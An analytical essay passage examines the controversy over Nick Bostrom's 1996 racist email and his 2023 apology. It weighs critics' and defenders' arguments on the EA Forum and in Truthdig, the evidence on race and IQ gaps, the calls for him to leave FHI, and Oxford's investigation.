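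*The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025), a Futurism article from September 2025 about Bostrom's views on AI, gave the episode half a sentence. It described a "minor controversy" over an email that "was uncovered in 2023". The same sentence mentioned FHI's closure in 2024, which might lead a reader to connect the two events, though Al-Sibai did not claim that one caused the other. The word "uncovered" also obscures Bostrom's role. By Torres's account, they had come across the email in 2022, and Bostrom himself made it public in January 2023.

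## Why critics called the apology inadequate, and what others replied

Few people defended the email, but the argument over the apology split the movement that Bostrom had helped to shape. The EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page lists ten posts with their scores, which reflect readers' votes. The highest score, 231, went to a post by Habiba Banu, who wrote that the apology failed badly. The next highest, 156, went to a defence of Bostrom by a user called Cinera. The scores are only a rough guide to opinion, since the moderators warned that people were creating accounts to vote and comment.

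### Reputation and remorse

Banu objected that the apology was defensive, and called it "cowardly" of Bostrom to stress the email's age, the low quality of other people's posts, his wish that everyone would forget all of it, and his fear of smears. Torres made the same complaint in Truthdig, arguing that Bostrom wrote as though he were the victim and treated the matter as public relations. Torres also quoted a line Bostrom had added to his website, about distractions that buzz around us "like a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitos". The line names nobody, and Torres took the mosquitoes to be Bostrom's critics but admitted that this was a guess.

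Bostrom's defenders correctly replied that the threat was real. Torres had the email and meant to publish it. They also thought it fair to mention that the thread had been about offensive speech. When one forum user asked why anyone would apologise except to protect their reputation, another answered that Bostrom could have tried to reduce the harm his words would do once public, which seems right. The threat explains why he apologised in January 2023, but he did not have to spend his first three paragraphs on it.

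One defender counted the opening of the 2023 apology in Bostrom's favour, arguing that a man who cared only about his image would have hidden his motive. That may be true, but the defender still concedes that concern for his image was a motive. Critics overreached too. One faulted the first apology for coming too quickly and the second for coming after 26 years, and a commenter reasonably asked when an apology would have been on time.

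### What he should have said about race and intelligence

Many critics objected less to the apology's tone than to what Bostrom had not retracted. He had not specifically withdrawn the claim about average scores, and he had left the question of genetic causes to others. Torres inferred that he still believed white people to be more intelligent. The acting director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote on Twitter that the apology should have unequivocally disavowed "race science". David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes a blog critical of EA, argued in an essay on the email that even the claim about average scores came from a long history of racist pseudoscience and must be rejected.

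Cinera, who is Black and had moved to Britain from Nigeria, instead thought slightly better of Bostrom after the affair, because he had not pretended to hold a more acceptable view. Cinera thought this kind of honesty was especially valuable in people who advise on humanity's future. Cinera declined to discuss the question of race and IQ itself. Others agreed that Bostrom should not pretend to be certain that genes play no role.

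Another Black forum user answered that honesty about a false and harmful belief is nothing to celebrate, and that nobody would praise a Holocaust denier's integrity. The user added that most of the Black people they had spoken to were deeply hurt. Cinera agreed that one person could not speak for all Black members of the movement. The comparison does not work for differences in average scores in the United States, which psychologists have documented. It would be stronger against a confident claim about genes, which Bostrom did not make.

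Psychologists have repeatedly measured a gap between the average IQ scores of Black and white Americans, but the gap is not fixed. In their 2012 review *Intelligence*, Richard Nisbett and colleagues reported that it had narrowed by about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly five points. They also reported that children adopted from working-class into middle-class homes gain 12 to 18 points, which shows that environment can substantially affect IQ scores. Banu pointed out that the international IQ databases behind claims about Black people worldwide are of poor quality.

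Genes account for some of the variation in scores among individuals within a population, but it does not follow that they account for a difference between groups who live in different conditions. Two handfuls of the same seed will grow to different average heights if one is planted in bad soil. Kevin Bird (2021) tested the genetic explanation using DNA variants associated with educational attainment. He found no good evidence that natural selection had caused African and European populations to diverge on these variants, and calculated that any genetic contribution to the gap would be much smaller than proponents of the genetic explanation claim. Such studies are limited because researchers found most of the variants in people of European ancestry, and the variants predict less well in everyone else. Some of Bostrom's defenders cited surveys in which more experts favoured a mixture of genes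 and environment than environment alone, but these surveys record what experts believe and are not themselves evidence about genes.

Bostrom could therefore have said that there is no good evidence for a genetic explanation, without pretending that anyone has ruled out every genetic influence. The appeal to honesty is a fairly good defence of his statement that this was "not my area of expertise", if one accepts that he had not looked into it. It does not explain why he said nothing specific about average scores. If he still believed his 1996 claim about them, honesty would have favoured saying so, and if he had changed his mind, he could have said that.

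One critic on the forum suggested that Bostrom would have done better to say that he had been an idiot to think and say such a thing, that gaps in scores exist and are closing too slowly, and that people should work harder to close them. A commenter found this inconsistent, because the same critic had written that nobody would trust a person who believed in racial differences in intelligence. The commenter thought a proposition could not be true in one wording and false in another. But the suggested wording differs in meaning from "Black people are more stupid", because it describes a closing gap in scores as a problem that someone might fix, rather than describing what people are like.

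### Whether he understood the harm

Banu wanted Bostrom to show that he knew where such ideas had led. She mentioned the roughly 60,000 people sterilised under American eugenics programmes, and Madison Grant, an American eugenicist whose book defendants at Nuremberg submitted in their defence. She argued that people have good reason to mistrust someone who repeats these views without any sign of knowing their history, though she did not think the subject was undiscussable or that one wrong remark online should condemn anybody. Bostrom mentioned the atrocities of the last century to explain which kind of eugenics he rejected, but he did not connect them with his email.

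A user called titotal judged the document purely as an apology, which by a standard list should acknowledge the offence, explain what happened, express remorse and offer to make amends. Titotal compared Bostrom to a man who insults someone's mother for being fat, apologises for his language, and then remarks that her body mass index really is well above average. Titotal counted one paragraph of apology and five on Bostrom's current views. There are actually four paragraphs after the main apology, and the last of them apologises again, but the proportions are still odd.

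In Truthdig, Torres similarly wanted an apology to show an understanding of the wrong and remorse for it, and to include concrete steps to put it right.

Bostrom's apology does well on remorse. He apologised "unreservedly", called the slur repulsive and said he recoiled from the email. The apology does worse on the other requirements. He never said whom the email might hurt, or why the example sentence, and not only the slur, was wrong. He listed donations he had already made, but did not offer them as amends.

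Some forum users questioned titotal's rules. One thought they suited private relationships, where the injured person can accept or refuse an offer of amends, but that a public offer can look like a cynical PR move. Another complained that a checklist teaches people how to appear sincere, and that a clumsy apology may reveal more of what its writer thinks. Titotal replied that the rules were about kindness, and that people can be kind without lying. This answers the charge of dishonesty but not the first commenter's worry about public amends.

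### The passage on eugenics

Titotal also thought that eugenics had no place in the apology, since the email had not mentioned it, and that by raising it, along with genetic differences between groups, Bostrom had helped fill the forum with arguments about race science. A commenter replied that Bostrom was right to address eugenics because critics had already accused him of being a eugenicist and would do so again. Torres's endnote about their forthcoming articles lends the commenter's argument some support.

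Another commenter answered that this only strengthened titotal's complaint, because it meant Bostrom had written a defence rather than an apology. People may apologise for one thing and defend themselves over another, but Bostrom did both in the same text, which was addressed partly to people he had insulted. He could have published the defence separately and later, when there was something to reply to.

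### Sandberg and the 1990s

In the Twitter thread where he shared the apology, Sandberg said that the email did not represent Bostrom's views or behaviour as he had seen them over 25 years. He also argued that the email had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context", and that applying present standards to old writing causes problems.

People who remembered the period disagreed. Truthdig quotes someone of Bostrom's age who had taken part in many freewheeling philosophical discussions and said the email would have been "shockingly racist" at any time in their life. Another, who had been a student in Britain in the mid-1990s, said it was just as offensive then. The email itself is better evidence than anyone's memory, and it counts against Sandberg, because Bostrom predicted in it that most people would think him a racist if he talked like that. Sandberg may have a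 point about the slur, since one forum commenter also thought that spelling it out, as opposed to calling someone by it, was less serious in the 1990s, but that point would not apply to the phrase "more stupid".

Sandberg's testimony about Bostrom's character deserves some weight because he had known Bostrom for so long. Torres dismissed it because Sandberg had cited Charles Murray approvingly. The more obvious reason for caution is that Sandberg and Bostrom were close colleagues and co-authors.

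### Torres's wider argument

Torres treated the email mainly as background to Bostrom's later writing. They said they believed in forgiveness and that a single statement should not define a career. But they argued that the same outlook runs through longtermism, which they called "eugenics on steroids". In a follow-up for Truthdig, *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres again traced the movement back to the 20th-century eugenics tradition.

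Besides the 2002 passage on "dysgenic" pressures, the critics' strongest evidence is a 2017 book chapter in which Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies" and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. According to Torres, one of these reported that Black people scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower than white people on vocabulary tests. The paper argued that earlier studies had missed the negative correlation partly because they left out nonwhite people. The chapter's claim did not mention race, but at least one of its sources relied partly on racial differences. This is a closer link to race than the 2002 passage offers, but citing a paper for one correlation does not commit anyone to its view of race.

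Much of the remaining criticism is about other people. Torres discussed the writer Scott Alexander, the podcaster Sam Harris and several others, and quoted a member of the Extropians list who wished for "the separation of the white and black races". Thorstad argued that the Extropians had been involved in several racist and sexist incidents that Bostrom must have known about. This is relevant to whether the movement tolerated such views, but is weak evidence about Bostrom, particularly as Torres noted that some members of the list had objected.

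Torres also quoted texts in which Bostrom opposed racism. In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom wrote that racism is unacceptable, along with sexism, speciesism, belligerent nationalism and religious intolerance. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which he wrote, condemns the coercion in the old eugenics programmes and says that transhumanists "strongly reject the racialist and classist assumptions" behind them. Torres thought the record contradicted these statements. They are still good evidence that Bostrom publicly opposed racial discrimination long before anyone confronted him with the email. They are weaker evidence that he had given up the claim about average scores, because a person who uses the word "racist" as narrowly as he did in 1996 can sincerely reject racism and still believe the claim.

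### No apology owed, or a better one

A user called Ives Parr argued that Bostrom had nothing to apologise for. Parr considered the email a minor transgression from decades ago, and thought that whoever searched the archive had wanted to ruin a reputation. Parr also asked why, if the words were so upsetting, nobody was angry with the people who had spread them to a far larger audience in 2023, including Bostrom. The question has some merit, but the wider audience in 2023 does not make the email acceptable in 1996, when some of its few original readers also objected. Parr also urged the movement to discuss "dysgenics" and genetic enhancement. The post has a score of −2 and no comments on the EA Forum.

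Another forum user, whose position fell between Parr's and Banu's, was glad that Bostrom had not distorted his beliefs under pressure but thought that both the email and the apology lacked appropriate feeling about the subject. The user argued that if someone analyzed the data and found that effective altruists were more racist, uglier and less intelligent than comparable groups, a decent person would report this carefully, and would not announce that EA is "harmful, racist, ugly, and stupid" and add that they liked the sentence. As an alternative, the user suggested saying that the American water system is poisoning Black people, followed by "I don't like this statement and think it is true."

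This is the most useful criticism of the email because it does not depend on settling any question about IQ, so Cinera and Banu could both accept it.

### The call for Bostrom to step down

On 4 March 2023 an anonymous forum user argued that Bostrom should give up the directorship of FHI and stay at Oxford as a professor and researcher. The user praised his intellectual work and said the aim was to let him do more of it. Much of the argument rested on complaints that predated the apology. The post described Bostrom as a micromanager who had gone through five to ten administrators in a decade and neglected the institute's relationship with the university.

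Ough supports part of this. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for research scholars, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford.

The anonymous author thought the apology had made things worse. Bostrom appeared to have published it without showing it to anyone first, and it had strained FHI's relations with the university, staff, funders and partner organisations. Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher in FHI's biosecurity group, had resigned, citing the director's "careless attitude" to social justice and "basic human decency".

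A former FHI employee agreed with the post's main argument and thought the lack of vetting showed judgement poor enough to disqualify Bostrom. Others objected that the post accused him of having "reused" the slur when he had quoted his old email, although he could have redacted the slur. One commenter argued that an angry reaction is a reason to remove someone only if the anger is justified, and that giving in to unjustified anger would compromise the movement's integrity. This is a sound reply to the argument that the reaction was grounds for removal, but it does not address the complaints about management. Another commenter thought it would be better to close FHI in an orderly way than to hand it to someone who might exploit its name.

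### Oxford's finding

Bostrom did not step down. According to Ough, the university suspended him while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues, and he returned to his duties after the investigation ended in his favour.

Bostrom posted an excerpt from the outcome, dated 10 August 2023, below his apology. In it, the university told him it did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, and that it considered the apology sincere. After an ellipsis, it praised his "acknowledgement of the distress your actions caused" and said he had begun a "journey of deep and meaningful reflection".

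Bostrom does not acknowledge any distress in the January apology. He presumably did so during the investigation. If so, the investigators heard something that Banu and titotal had looked for and not found. That makes the finding better informed than the public argument about his sincerity, and it counts against Torres's view that he cared mainly about public relations.

But a sincere apology can still be inadequate, and the excerpt does not address whether this one was. It also does not define "racist views". If the university counted the claim about average scores as racist, it must have concluded that Bostrom did not hold it in 2023. If it was using a narrower definition, like the one in his email, he might have satisfied the investigators without giving up the claim. The excerpt gives no reasons and does not address whether the email itself was racist, though Oxford had condemned the views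 in it seven months earlier.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university had denied any connection between the closure and the email. The institute's hiring freeze began in late 2020, well before the apology, and its staff saw this and a freeze on fundraising as attempts to stifle their work.
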